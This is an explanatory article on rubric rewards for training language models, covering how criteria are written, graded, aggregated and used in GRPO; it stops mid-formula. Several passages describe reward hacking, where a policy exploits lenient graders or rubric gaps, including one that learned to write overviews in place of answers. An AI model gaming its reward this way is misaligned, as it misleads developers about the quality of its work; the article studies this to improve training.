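# Rubric rewards: generating, verifying and testing the criteria used to train AI models

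## What a rubric reward is and where it can fail

A rubric reward is a score given to an AI model's answer by checking it against a written list of criteria. Developers use it in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each one, and changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For language models, this happens in post-training, after the model has learned to predict text by training on a very large amount of writing. The model improves at whatever the score measures, even if that isn't what its developers want.

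### Human preferences and automatic checks

The older source of the number is human preference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. These preference pairs become training data for a second model, the reward model, which learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. In the common Bradley-Terry form, the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a person would prefer answer *a* to answer *b*:

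$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Once the reward model fits the human labels well enough, it replaces the human labelers and can score as many answers as training requires.

A reward model gives a score without reasons, and it learns whatever tended to separate preferred answers from rejected ones in its training data. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists response length, formatting quirks and annotator biases among the things such models overfit to, and adds that the method needs large numbers of comparisons. Scale AI, the data company that employs the researchers, warns in its own *rubrics as rewards* that a model can learn to be persuasive instead of good.

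Training on mathematics and code can avoid this problem. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a deterministic check, such as a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against tests. In the scheme described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a correct answer earns a positive reward and any other answer earns zero. Researchers have since applied RLVR to reading text in images and counting objects, but, as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out, it still needs a ground truth to check against. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi, gives mathematics and competition programming as typical verifiable tasks and writing a research report as a typical non-verifiable one.

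Medical advice, like a research report, has no answer key. If a parent writes "My baby has a fever", good replies can differ in order, tone and length, and a single sentence can make a reply bad. Requiring an exact match would reject nearly every good reply, and a reward model might well give the highest score to the longest one.

### Criteria, and the models that write and apply them

The word *rubric* comes from education, where it means a marking scheme. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define it for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output, with criteria separate enough that a grader can check each one independently. A criterion is one item on the list. In the most fine-grained form it is a plain yes-or-no proposition, so that the grader decides whether an answer does something and never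 how well. A rubric for the feverish baby might look like this:

| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Advises urgent medical care if the baby is under three months old | Essential | 1.0 |
| Asks for the baby's age and temperature | Important | 0.7 |
| Mentions fluids | Optional | 0.3 |
| Mentions light clothing | Optional | 0.3 |
| Avoids recommending aspirin | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The labels and their weights follow Gunjal and colleagues. A pitfall is a mistake to avoid, but the criterion is worded positively, so an answer earns the 0.9 by leaving aspirin out. The rubric is instance-specific, meaning it is written for one prompt. The alternative is to use one general list ("is concise", "contains correct information") for every prompt.

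Instance-specific rubrics require writing many criteria. For HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria covering 5,000 conversations. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, write about 155,000 criteria for some 20,000 medical prompts. A model that writes rubrics is called the rubric generator. The grader, which many papers call a judge or a verifier, is usually another language model. It reads the prompt, the answer and the criteria, and returns a verdict on each criterion. The policy is the model being trained, whose answers the grader reads.

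What remains is to turn the verdicts into one number, a step that goes by the name of aggregation. The usual rule, and the one in *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), is a weighted average. For a rubric of *n* criteria the reward is

$$R = \frac{w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_n v_n}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

where each *w* is the weight of a criterion, and the matching *v* is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. The weights in the fever rubric add up to 3.2, so an answer that meets everything except the item on clothing scores 2.9/3.2, or about 0.91. Dividing by the total keeps prompts with long and short rubrics on the same scale. Some systems skip the arithmetic and ask the grader for one overall score after it has read the whole list.

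Gunjal and colleagues show that a verifiable reward is a special case of a rubric reward, with a single criterion of weight 1 and a program as the grader. The practical difference is larger than this suggests, because a language model grader, unlike a program, may not return the same verdict every time. *Autorubric* (2026) describes rubric rewards as interpretable but not deterministically verifiable. That seems right, since anyone can read the criteria but can't be certain that the verdicts are correct.

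### One training step with GRPO

Much of the work on rubric rewards trains the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematics. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers that the same policy gave to the same prompt, rather than with an absolute standard.

Each training step begins by sampling several answers to each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues draw 16 per prompt. NVIDIA does the same in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), with 128 prompts per step, for a total of 2,048 answers. If each prompt had a rubric of five criteria, the grader would have to make more than 10,000 judgments before the model could be updated. This is affordable only because the grader is also a model. *Autorubric* puts the cost of grading at roughly $12 for 50 steps in a much smaller experiment, which used 402 prompts with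 about seven expert-curated criteria each.

Four answers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the policy gives these replies to the parent, and the grader applies the fever rubric to each:

| Answer | Content | Reward | Standardised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Meets all five criteria | 1.00 | +1.32 |
| B | Sends babies under three months to urgent care and avoids aspirin, but does nothing else on the list | 0.59 | −0.08 |
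| C | Asks for age and temperature, mentions fluids and clothing, avoids aspirin, but omits urgent care | 0.69 | +0.24 |
| D | Mentions fluids and clothing, and recommends aspirin | 0.19 | −1.48 |

The last column is what GRPO learns from. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, here 0.62, and divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.29:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

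The result is the answer's advantage. The update raises the probability of the tokens (words and word fragments) in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one. Every token in an answer carries the same advantage, so the update doesn't distinguish the sentences that earned the credit from the rest, even though the grader's verdicts were specific. To keep the update small, a clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a set fraction from its old value, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference copy of itself. Then the policy samples new answers and the cycle repeats.

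Laboratories compute the advantage in different ways. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) subtracts the group mean from the reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. A group whose rubric rewards differ by only a few hundredths therefore has very little influence on the policy. Dividing would make those small differences count as much as large ones, which is undesirable if they are grader noise.

The model learns nothing from a group of answers with equal rewards. If all the answers meet all five criteria, or all fail all five, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. A single criterion can also have no effect on the comparison. If every answer avoids aspirin, the aspirin item adds the same amount to every reward, and subtracting the mean cancels it. Such a criterion is saturated. In DeepSeek's version, it still shrinks the remaining differences between answers, because its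 weight counts toward the total. Without the aspirin item, the weights would add up to 2.3 instead of 3.2, and those differences would be about 40% larger.

### From written principles to rubric rewards

Training on written criteria is older than the phrase "rubric reward". *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces it to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method in which a model gives feedback on answers based on a fixed set of written principles. In 2024, OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards showed that natural-language rules could supply part of the reward directly, mainly for safety behaviour. Both methods used general criteria that stayed the same whatever the user asked about.

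Reward models began using criteria specific to each prompt in the spring of 2025. DeepSeek's *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) prompts the judge to state further criteria specific to the query, weight them, and then score the answers from 1 to 10. Because the judge writes these criteria each time it judges, they may differ between two judgements of the same prompt. HealthBench followed in May with fixed criteria for each conversation, but used them for testing, not training.

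Two papers in July 2025 brought fixed lists of criteria, written for each prompt, into training. Viswanathan and colleagues, in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, scored answers against a checklist and trained on the resulting preferences between pairs of answers, a method that needs no separate reward during training. Gunjal and colleagues used the rubric score directly as the reward in GRPO and reported gains over judges that gave a single overall score. They wrote each rubric once, so they scored every new answer to a prompt on the same criteria. Most later work builds on fixed rubrics or tries to make them less rigid.

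### Use by AI laboratories

DeepSeek's reports give the clearest evidence that rubric rewards are used outside research papers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) uses rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks. For general tasks, a generative reward model (a language model that writes out its judgement) scores answers with a separate rubric for each prompt. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops conventional scalar reward models. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek prepares rubric-guided training data and trains the policy to answer and to act as its own grader at the same time. DeepSeek says this gives robust scoring with only a small set of human annotations, but it also means that the grader changes whenever the policy does.

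Moonshot uses rubrics in two ways to train Kimi K2. A judge model checks simulated tool-use sessions against task rubrics and keeps the good ones as training data. During reinforcement learning, Kimi K2 uses a set of rubrics to compare pairs of its own answers.

Other laboratories have kept a mixture of reward methods. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA trained a generative reward model on preference data, so the reward still depends on preference pairs. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, describes combining rules, trained reward models and language-model judges, on the grounds that rules are precise but narrow, reward models are steady but easier to exploit, and judges are harder to exploit but noisier. The judges may return structured evaluations, which are similar to rubrics but not clearly the same thing.

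By November 2026, reinforcement learning with verifiable or rubric-graded rewards was a standard stage of post-training, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). The paper also notes that laboratories usually train on many datasets at once, so the results don't show which dataset produced a gain. A laboratory's use of rubric rewards is therefore weak evidence about how much they help, though it is decent evidence that its engineers find them useful.

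### Criteria, grader and aggregation

A policy can earn a high rubric reward with a poor answer because of a fault in the grader, the rubric or the aggregation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exploiting the grader from exploiting what the rubric leaves out. Both are forms of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without raising the quality it stands for. Aggregation can go wrong even when the grader and the rubric are sound.

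The criteria fail when they require the wrong things or omit the right ones. An answer could meet all five items of the fever rubric, recommend a dangerous dose of paracetamol, and still score 1.0. A better grader wouldn't help, because no criterion covers the dose. Bad criteria can also lower the scores of good answers. One of the rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues print is for a question about the solubility of boric acid that mentions "immulcifiers", apparently a garbling of emulsifiers. The generator turned this into a criterion, labelled Important, that the answer should explain how immulcifiers change solubility. An answer that pointed out the mistake might lose marks for it.

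Even when a criterion is sound, the grader can misjudge whether an answer meets it. Suppose a criterion requires advice to seek urgent care, and an answer says that parents of very young babies "may wish to speak to a doctor at some point". A lenient grader might accept this, and a policy that produces thousands of answers has many chances to hit on wording that is wrongly rewarded. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), extending reinforcement learning beyond checkable domains makes it strongly dependent on the verifier's quality. GRPO adds another difficulty because it uses the size of the gaps between rewards as well as their order. *R3* (2025) found that training on pairs, where only the order counts, generally gave stronger and more stable results than GRPO with reward models of comparable size, and attributes the difference to badly calibrated scores. That explanation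 is plausible, but the comparison also changes the training method, which could account for some of the difference.

Aggregation fails when the total ranks the answers badly even though the criteria are reasonable and the verdicts are correct. This happens in the table of four answers. Answer B tells the parent of a very young baby to get urgent care, which is the one Essential item. Answer C omits this advice but earns credit for the smaller items. C scores 0.69 and B scores 0.59, so the update makes C more likely and B slightly less likely. Any weight above 1.3 for the urgent-care criterion would put B ahead, but the label "Essential" gives a developer no reason to choose such a weight over 1.0.

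## Writing criteria from the task, a reference answer or expert knowledge

A developer with preference pairs can base criteria on the differences between preferred and rejected answers. Without such pairs, the developer has to draw on the prompt, a good answer to it, or people who know the subject. A language model usually writes the criteria, so part of the rubric also comes from what that model learned in training.

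### Starting from a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues start with a prompt and a reference answer, an existing answer that the developer treats as correct. They require the rubric to draw on expert knowledge, with the reference answer used in place of an expert. The rubric should also cover several aspects of quality, including completeness, safety and common mistakes, and mark some criteria as more important than others. Each item should be self-contained, so that a grader can check it without looking anything up.

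*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the last requirement with the question of why water expands when it freezes. A criterion that requires a scientifically accurate explanation works only if the grader knows the science. If the criterion instead requires the answer to attribute the expansion to hydrogen bonding, the grader only has to look for that fact.

The generator receives the prompt, the reference answer and instructions to write 7 to 20 items, depending on how complex the question is. Each item has a short title, a one-sentence description, a weight and one of four labels. Essential items are critical facts or safety checks, and an answer that omits one is invalid. Important items concern key reasoning or completeness. Optional items add helpful style or depth, and Pitfall items describe common mistakes for that prompt. The released data averages 7.5 items per prompt,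 close to the minimum.

In one printed example, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis (a dangerous excess of acid in the blood) over the first four hours. In the reference answer, the full correction is calculated as 780 milliequivalents, and the recommended starting dose is about 150. The generator wrote an Essential criterion for the formula, another for the recommendation of 150, and an Important one for explaining why a partial correction is safer. A grader with no medical training could check all three. The grader would also reject an answer that recommended a different safe dose, and if the reference answer were wrong, the rubric would reward the same error.

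A short reference answer supplies much less material for criteria. The reference answer to the boric acid question with the garbled word "immulcifiers" is a single sentence about boric acid being more soluble in ethanol than in benzene. Only one of the seven criteria restates it. The other six, including the one on immulcifiers, come from the question or from the generator's own knowledge. Reference answers do seem to help, since models scored a few points higher when the rubrics used to train them were written with reference answers.

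In training, pitfall items have a weight of +0.9, so they have to describe good behaviour, as the aspirin item in the fever rubric does. But the generation prompt calls for a description of the fault, for instance with the words "Does not mention", and a negative weight. The bicarbonate rubric contains such an item, for answers that leave out the risks of rapid correction. With the positive training weight, it would reward that omission. Gunjal and colleagues may have rephrased such items before training, but anyone reusing the data should check that each item's wording fits the sign of its weight.

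### Starting from the instruction

Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback, a method from Viswanathan and colleagues, can be used for the many prompts that have no reference answer. Each checklist is a set of yes-or-no questions, and a response should count as acceptable only if the answer to every question is yes. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, the questions are whether the text is in Spanish and whether the translation is accurate and complete.

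The simplest way to get a checklist is to ask a language model to extract one from the instruction, but the checklist may mostly repeat the instruction. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore first have four small models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, answer the instruction. A 72-billion-parameter model then reads their answers, lists the ways an answer could fail, and gives each item a weight from 0 to 100. The researchers produced checklists this way for 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, without needing anyone to label one answer as better than another.

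They compared the two methods by hand on 50 instructions and preferred the checklists based on sample answers in 56% of cases, against 38% for direct extraction. Each item more often covered only one thing (90% against 68%), and the lists seemed more comprehensive (82% against 74%). GPT-4o also preferred these checklists overall across 500 pairs, but rated them as less comprehensive (65% against 69%). Sample answers may therefore improve the criteria without making the list more complete. The checklists based on sample answers also gave better results in training. They raised the average score on IFEval, a test of whether models obey formatting instructions, from 77.3 to 78.6, while the directly extracted checklists lowered it to 76.9.

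Both methods aim for criteria that follow from the instruction, so they tend to miss what the user expects but doesn't say. In early experiments, the policy sometimes learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, which no user thinks to forbid. The researchers therefore added the same item to every checklist, with the maximum weight, requiring the answer to address the request directly and suit its context.

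### Merging criteria from several models

Another way to fill the gaps is to ask more than one model. For *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built rubrics for about 110,000 prompts in three stages. In the first, a model writes criteria after reading the prompt, some general principles and a sample answer, which is included to keep the criteria from becoming generic. In the second, several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, contribute their own lists, and a model merges them, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts. In the third, a model reads two high-scoring answers and makes the rubric harder by adding criteria that separate exceptional answers from excellent ones. For example, a check that code is correct might become a check that it handles a particular edge case within a given running time. In medicine and writing, the finished rubrics average more than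 30 criteria per prompt.

Merging removes a blind spot only if at least one of the models doesn't share it. The third stage chooses its two model answers by their scores on the rubric, so an answer with a serious fault that the existing criteria miss can still become a standard of excellence. Even a strong model, Qwen3-235B, scores only about 0.6 on the finished rubrics, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that the criteria leave room for improvement. But irrelevant or mistaken criteria would also lower the scores.

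Their comparison with the older recipe is better evidence. They rewrote the rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions and trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on each version. The model scored 47.7 on HealthBench with the original rubrics and 62.1 with the new ones. The result doesn't show how much merging contributed, because the rubric generators and the rest of the procedure also changed.

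A developer can also generate the missing pairs. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) improves the rubric for a single prompt over several rounds, using synthetic pairs of answers to decide which version is better. A language model makes the comparison and may be wrong about answers it can't verify, such as complex code. Each round also adds computation.

### When the prompt is too vague

All these methods take the prompt as given, which Zhang and colleagues argue limits how good the rubric can be. No list could cover all the good ways to answer "explain machine learning", so the generator falls back on vague criteria, which graders apply inconsistently. Narrowing the prompt to fix this can make the problem worse.

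The main example is a user's question about what testosterone level is safe for men. One rewrite of the question asked for the upper limit of the normal range according to a specific 2018 guideline. The generator then wrote criteria requiring the figure of 916 nanograms per decilitre and an explicit attribution to the guideline. All four of the policy's answers failed all six criteria, so they received equal rewards and provided no learning signal for GRPO.

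QUBRIC rewrites the prompt and designs the rubric together. Four strong models answer the original question, and the pipeline extracts the key points from their answers. It then picks one or two of these points and builds a scenario in which they are the only valid core answer. For example, a man's question about what testosterone level is safe became a case in which a sports medicine consultant has to assess an Olympic powerlifter with a reading of 1,450. The new criteria include ruling out natural causes and considering outside sources of the hormone. Ten of the 13 criteria separated the four answers. The drawback is that the model no longer practises on the original question, which probably didn't come from a specialist.

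The trained model nevertheless improved on ordinary test prompts. Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 8,000 rewritten prompts and measured it on the hard prompts of ArenaHard, a test that compares the quality of answers:

| Training | ArenaHard, hard prompts |
|---|---|
| Before rubric training | 71.0 |
| Rubrics for the original prompts | 68.6 |
| Scenarios written without key points | 73.6 |
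| Full method without the difficulty filter | 69.7 |
| Full method | 76.5 |

Rubric training on the original prompts made the model slightly worse, which fits the argument. But the difficulty filter, which keeps only prompts and rubrics that the policy passes 20% to 50% of the time, matters almost as much as the rewriting. The average score on three tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning rose from 56.4 to 62.7, although each result comes from a single run. The score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows formatting instructions, fell slightly from 84.0 to 82.3.

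### Expert writing and ways to reuse it

Experts can write criteria that neither the prompt nor a general-purpose model would supply, but this takes a lot of time. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, or about 185 each. Sharma and colleagues (2025) report in *ResearchRubrics* that a test with just over 2,500 expert-written criteria took more than 2,800 hours of human labour. That is about an hour per criterion, though the hours presumably include writing the prompts. At that rate, one person would need nearly 80 years of full-time work to write the 155,000 medical criteria that GPT-4o wrote for Gunjal and colleagues.

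Many of the criteria experts add cover things users expect but don't state. In one HealthBench conversation, a user in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric rewards advice to raise the hips if the umbilical cord slips out ahead of the baby, and deducts ten points for recommending manoeuvres that a person giving birth can't perform on herself. Sharma and colleagues found that in late 2025 even the leading research agents from Google and OpenAI met less than 68% of experts' criteria on average, mainly because they missed implicit context and reasoned poorly about what they had retrieved.

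In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) asked a 14-billion-parameter model to write a rubric for the same conversation. From the prompt alone, it produced ten sensible but mostly generic criteria, such as recommending immediate transfer and listing warning signs. It also gave negative points to five kinds of good behaviour, including not playing down the urgency. Taken literally, the rubric would give zero to an answer that met all ten criteria, adding 17 points and then deducting 17.

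RubricRAG reuses rubrics that experts have already written. For each new prompt, it finds similar prompts that have physicians' rubrics (20 in the HealthBench experiments) and shows them to the generator as examples. With these examples, the rubric for the labour conversation became more specific, adding criteria on the limited resources and on preparing for transport. It still had no criterion on a prolapsed cord, and it rewarded having a birth plan, which is late advice for someone already in labour. It also counted the same idea twice, giving points for urging a transfer and deducting points for failing to. Across 300 conversations, the correlation between scores from generated rubrics and scores from the physicians' own rose from 0.43 to 0.55. With random examples it reached 0.47, so about a third of the improvement came from seeing any physicians' rubrics at all.

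Criteria can also come from work that experts have already published. According to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ResearchQA covers 21,400 research questions and draws many of its criteria from survey papers that experts wrote for other purposes.

Experts can also write general criteria once and leave a model to adapt them. In *APTER* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), physicians wrote 50 criteria for medicine and doctoral students wrote 103 for mathematics. A model selects the relevant ones for each prompt and turns them into specific checks, without a reference answer. A policy trained on the resulting rubrics scored 50.5 on a sample of HealthBench, against 47.3 for one trained on rubrics made without the expert criteria. Part of that gain came from a stage in which models audit and refine the rubrics, because the score was 48.2 before that stage. On two of the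 three mathematics tests, the unrefined expert-based rubrics did worse than those made without the expert criteria.

### Whether a fixed list can be enough

A good general list would avoid the work of writing criteria for every prompt. Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, a method in which a model writes new criteria for each prompt before scoring, prove that any fixed, finite list fails for some true reward. Let each criterion *c* assign a number to every pair of prompt and answer, and let *R* be the true quality. For any list of *n* criteria, there is an *R* that varies between answers and satisfies

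$$\min_{\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n,\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\left(R-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i c_i-\beta\right)^2\right]=\mathrm{Var}(R)$$

The left side is the smallest average squared error that any weighted sum of the criteria can achieve. The right side is the error from always guessing the average quality.

The proof subtracts each criterion's average and treats the result as a vector, with covariance as the dot product. The *n* criteria span at most *n* dimensions. With enough different prompts and answers, the space of possible quality functions has more than *n* dimensions, so it contains a direction at right angles to every criterion. A true reward in that direction has zero covariance with each criterion, and therefore with every weighted sum of them.

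For example, suppose a user wants exactly one recommendation for getting to the airport, and the rubric checks whether the answer recommends the train and whether it recommends the bus. Suppose also that answers recommending both, only the train, only the bus, or neither are equally common.

| Recommends the train | Recommends the bus | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
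| No | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 |

Whatever the weights, the two good answers have the same average score as the two bad ones, so the score doesn't predict quality. But the theorem concerns weighted sums. A grader that looked at both verdicts and called an answer good when it met exactly one of the two criteria would make no mistakes.

The theorem proves only that such a reward exists, not that it is common or resembles anything people want. Gupta and colleagues present it as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, not as a refutation of their use in practice. The theorem also doesn't favour criteria written for each prompt. Once fixed, a rubric generator and a grader also assign one number to every pair of prompt and answer. That number can serve as the single criterion in the theorem, so this method also fails for some true reward. The paper's claim that new criteria can avoid the problem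 is an informal conjecture, which depends on the generator finding the right ones.

APTER's experiments suggest that this condition matters. On HealthBench, a short list of generic criteria did about as well (47.8) as rubrics written for each question without an expert framework (47.3). On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the generic list did better, with 39.3 against 33.0. The rubrics that Wang and colleagues adapted from expert criteria did better than either, with 50.5 on HealthBench and 41.6 on the AIME.

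## Deriving criteria from preferred and rejected answers

A preference label records which of two answers someone preferred, but not why. The contrastive method gives a language model the prompt, both answers and the label, and has it write criteria that account for the choice.

Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever, and a labeller prefers the answer that asks how old the baby is. A model comparing the two answers could write "Asks for the baby's age" as a criterion, which separates at least one pair of real answers. A model that sees only the prompt may write a criterion that every answer meets, which has no effect in GRPO. But the preferred answer might also be shorter and use bullet points, and a criterion rewarding either feature would explain the label just as well.

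### Hard rules and principles

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to roughly 36,000 preference pairs, many of them labelled by models. For some general questions, they paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by GPT-4. For science and medicine, several models answered each question and two existing reward models ranked the answers. Criteria that explain these labels may reproduce the reward models' faults.

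GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rubrics in three steps. First, it listed the prompt's explicit demands, such as a word limit, as hard rules. Second, it noted specific reasons why the preferred answer was better. Third, it turned each reason into a general principle. For a request to describe a vivid character in fewer than two paragraphs, the hard rules include the paragraph limit, and the principles include using original expressions and staying focused.

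The instructions prohibit any principle that mentions a particular name, number or fact. This stops the model from copying details out of the preferred answer, but it also means a principle can't state the facts it requires an answer to get right. Such a principle wouldn't help a grader that can't already explain why water expands when it freezes.

After discarding rubrics that led a judge to the wrong answer, the researchers trained two models, both starting from Qwen3-8B. The generator learned to write each rubric from the prompt alone, so it also works on prompts that have no answers yet. The grader reads the prompt, the rubric and two answers, gives its reasons, and names the better answer without computing a weighted total. Its training examples were created by instructing a judge to begin with the most important objective rule. In the character example, two other judge models preferred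 a longer, rambling answer, while the OpenRubrics grader rejected it for breaking the paragraph limit.

Liu, Xu and colleagues measured how often each system picks the preferred answer, averaged over ten sets of labelled pairs:

| System | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B, writing and applying its own rubrics | 57.7 |
| Best 7B reward model in the comparison (RM-R1) | 61.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite without a rubric | 64.9 |
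| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite with rubrics from GPT-4.1-mini | 71.3 |
| OpenRubrics' trained generator and grader (8B each) | 70.1 |
| The same, taking the majority of five verdicts | 73.0 |

GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite also produced the training data, so the two small models nearly match their teachers. The 8.4-point lead over RM-R1 is harder to interpret because RM-R1-7B starts from an older base model. Training Qwen3-8B on the same pairs without the rubrics would be a better test of their effect.

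### Comparing the answers before writing criteria

Liu, Yan and colleagues (*CDRRM*, 2026) argue that writing criteria in a single step produces too many of them. When they randomly removed up to three criteria from each rubric in a training set and retrained the grader, its accuracy stayed within 0.42 percentage points of 95.65%. They conclude that many of the criteria were redundant, but accuracy would also have changed little if the grader's judgments depended little on the rubric.

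In their method, a teacher model, Qwen3-235B, first diagnoses each answer. It selects the relevant aspects from a list of eight, such as factual accuracy and conciseness, and decides whether the answer passes or fails on each. For every finding, it has to quote the answer and point to the part of the prompt that makes the finding relevant. It then reads the two diagnoses together and writes a short list of rules that distinguish the two answers. An 8-billion-parameter generator learns from 3,000 examples of the teacher's work.

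In one published example, the prompt asks for a C++ function named `int_to_mini_romank`. Both answers convert numbers to Roman numerals correctly, but the rejected one leaves the final "k" off the name. Without a rubric, Qwen3-8B treated the correct name as a typo and chose the wrong answer. The CDRRM rubric required the exact name, and with it the judge chose correctly.

Across three benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.4% without a rubric and 79.0% with rubrics from a generator trained on one-step examples. It averaged 85.8% with rubrics from the CDRRM generator, so most of the improvement came from diagnosing the answers first. The best CDRRM system, with 14 billion parameters, scored 88.3%, compared with 83.5% for the strongest earlier rubric-based model. The paper reports this 4.8-point difference as a relative improvement of 5.7%.

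Unlike the OpenRubrics generator, the CDRRM generator reads both answers every time it writes a rubric, even after training, so it can write a rule against a specific flaw, such as one answer stopping mid-sentence. The generator therefore does part of the judging, and some of the gain may come from examining the answers twice. Needing a pair of answers for each rubric also makes the method awkward to use in GRPO. Comparing every pair among 16 answers would take 120 rubrics per prompt, and the answers would no longer all be judged by the same criteria. Liu, Yan and colleagues leave training a policy to future work.

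### A general list from 70 pairs

Preference pairs can also produce one short list of criteria for all prompts. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Auto-Rubric, a method that doesn't train any model. Qwen3-32B writes criteria for one pair at a time and checks whether a judge using them picks the preferred answer. If not, it revises them, up to ten times.

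The criteria from different pairs overlap heavily, so the next step selects a varied subset. An embedding model turns each criterion into a vector, with similar criteria pointing in similar directions. For a set of *n* criteria whose vectors form the columns of a matrix *E*, the method computes a coding rate:

$$C = \frac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 n}E^{\top}E\right)$$

The determinant grows as the vectors point in more different directions. With vectors of length 1 and the paper's setting of ε = 0.5, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding an unrelated criterion raises the rate to 1.10, while adding an exact copy leaves it at 0.80. Adding a copy of either criterion to a set of two unrelated ones lowers the rate from 1.10 to 1.07. The algorithm keeps adding the criterion that raises the rate most, and stops when the gains run out. The formula measures only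 variety, so a mistaken criterion can raise the rate if it differs from the others.

Xie and colleagues work through the pairs in batches of ten. The process stopped after 70 pairs with about 60 criteria, which a model then arranged under five headings, including factual accuracy and following the user's requirements. With this list, Qwen3-8B's average on four benchmarks rose from 81.8% to 84.6%. Five runs on different samples of pairs gave nearly the same results, so the gain doesn't depend on a lucky sample.

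On RewardBench2, one of the four benchmarks, Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% when it judged with the list. A conventional reward model that Skywork trained from the same base on 26 million pairs scored 78.2%. But Qwen3-8B decided by majority vote over ten verdicts, reasoning before each one. Another Skywork reward model, built on Llama, averaged 90.9% on the four benchmarks, well above Qwen3-8B with the list.

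It is also unclear how much Auto-Rubric's elaborate selection of criteria adds. Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method for extracting principles from preference pairs, gave Qwen3-8B an average of 84.5%, almost the same as Auto-Rubric. With the larger Qwen3-32B as judge, Auto-Rubric was clearly better, at 86.3% against 83.5%. But on RewardBench2, a random selection of criteria gave that judge more than half of the full method's improvement.

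These measurements also raise doubt about how much CDRRM's rubrics would help a judge that reasons before grading. The judge template printed in the CDRRM paper turns off Qwen3's reasoning mode, and its Qwen3-8B judge scores 74.7% on RM-Bench without a rubric and 86.1% with one. Xie and colleagues left reasoning on, and the same model scored 86.9% without a rubric and only 88.3% with theirs. The prompts also differed, but a rubric may help mainly by making the grader examine the answers more carefully, which a reasoning model already does.

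*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) likewise merges criteria from many pairs into one bank, and *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies a similar approach to images.

### Training the generator and the grader in turn

Reinforcement learning can reward a generator for writing a better rubric than GPT-4.1-mini would, which training it to imitate GPT-4.1-mini does not do. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reward the generator when its rubric leads the grader to choose the preferred answer. Their system, Rubric-ARM, starts with a generator and a grader trained on examples, as in OpenRubrics.

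Rubric-ARM alternates between training the grader and training the generator, so that neither has to learn from a model that is changing at the same time. It first holds the generator fixed, uses it to write one rubric for each pair, and trains the grader with GRPO. The grader gets one reward for picking the preferred answer and another for addressing every criterion in the required format. Rubric-ARM then holds the grader fixed and trains the generator, which gets a reward of 1 if the grader picks the preferred answer after reading the rubric, and 0 otherwise. The next round repeats both stages on new pairs.

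Xu and colleagues justify training the grader first with an argument about variance. Each update relies on random samples, and variance measures how much the update changes from one sample to the next. Let *p(r)* be the probability that the grader picks the preferred answer when given rubric *r*. Let *u* be the gradient of the log-probability of what a model wrote, with the subscript *j* for the grader and *r* for the generator. With the rubric fixed, the variance of a grader update is

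$$p(r)\,(1-p(r))\,\lVert u_j\rVert^2$$

and the variance of a generator update is

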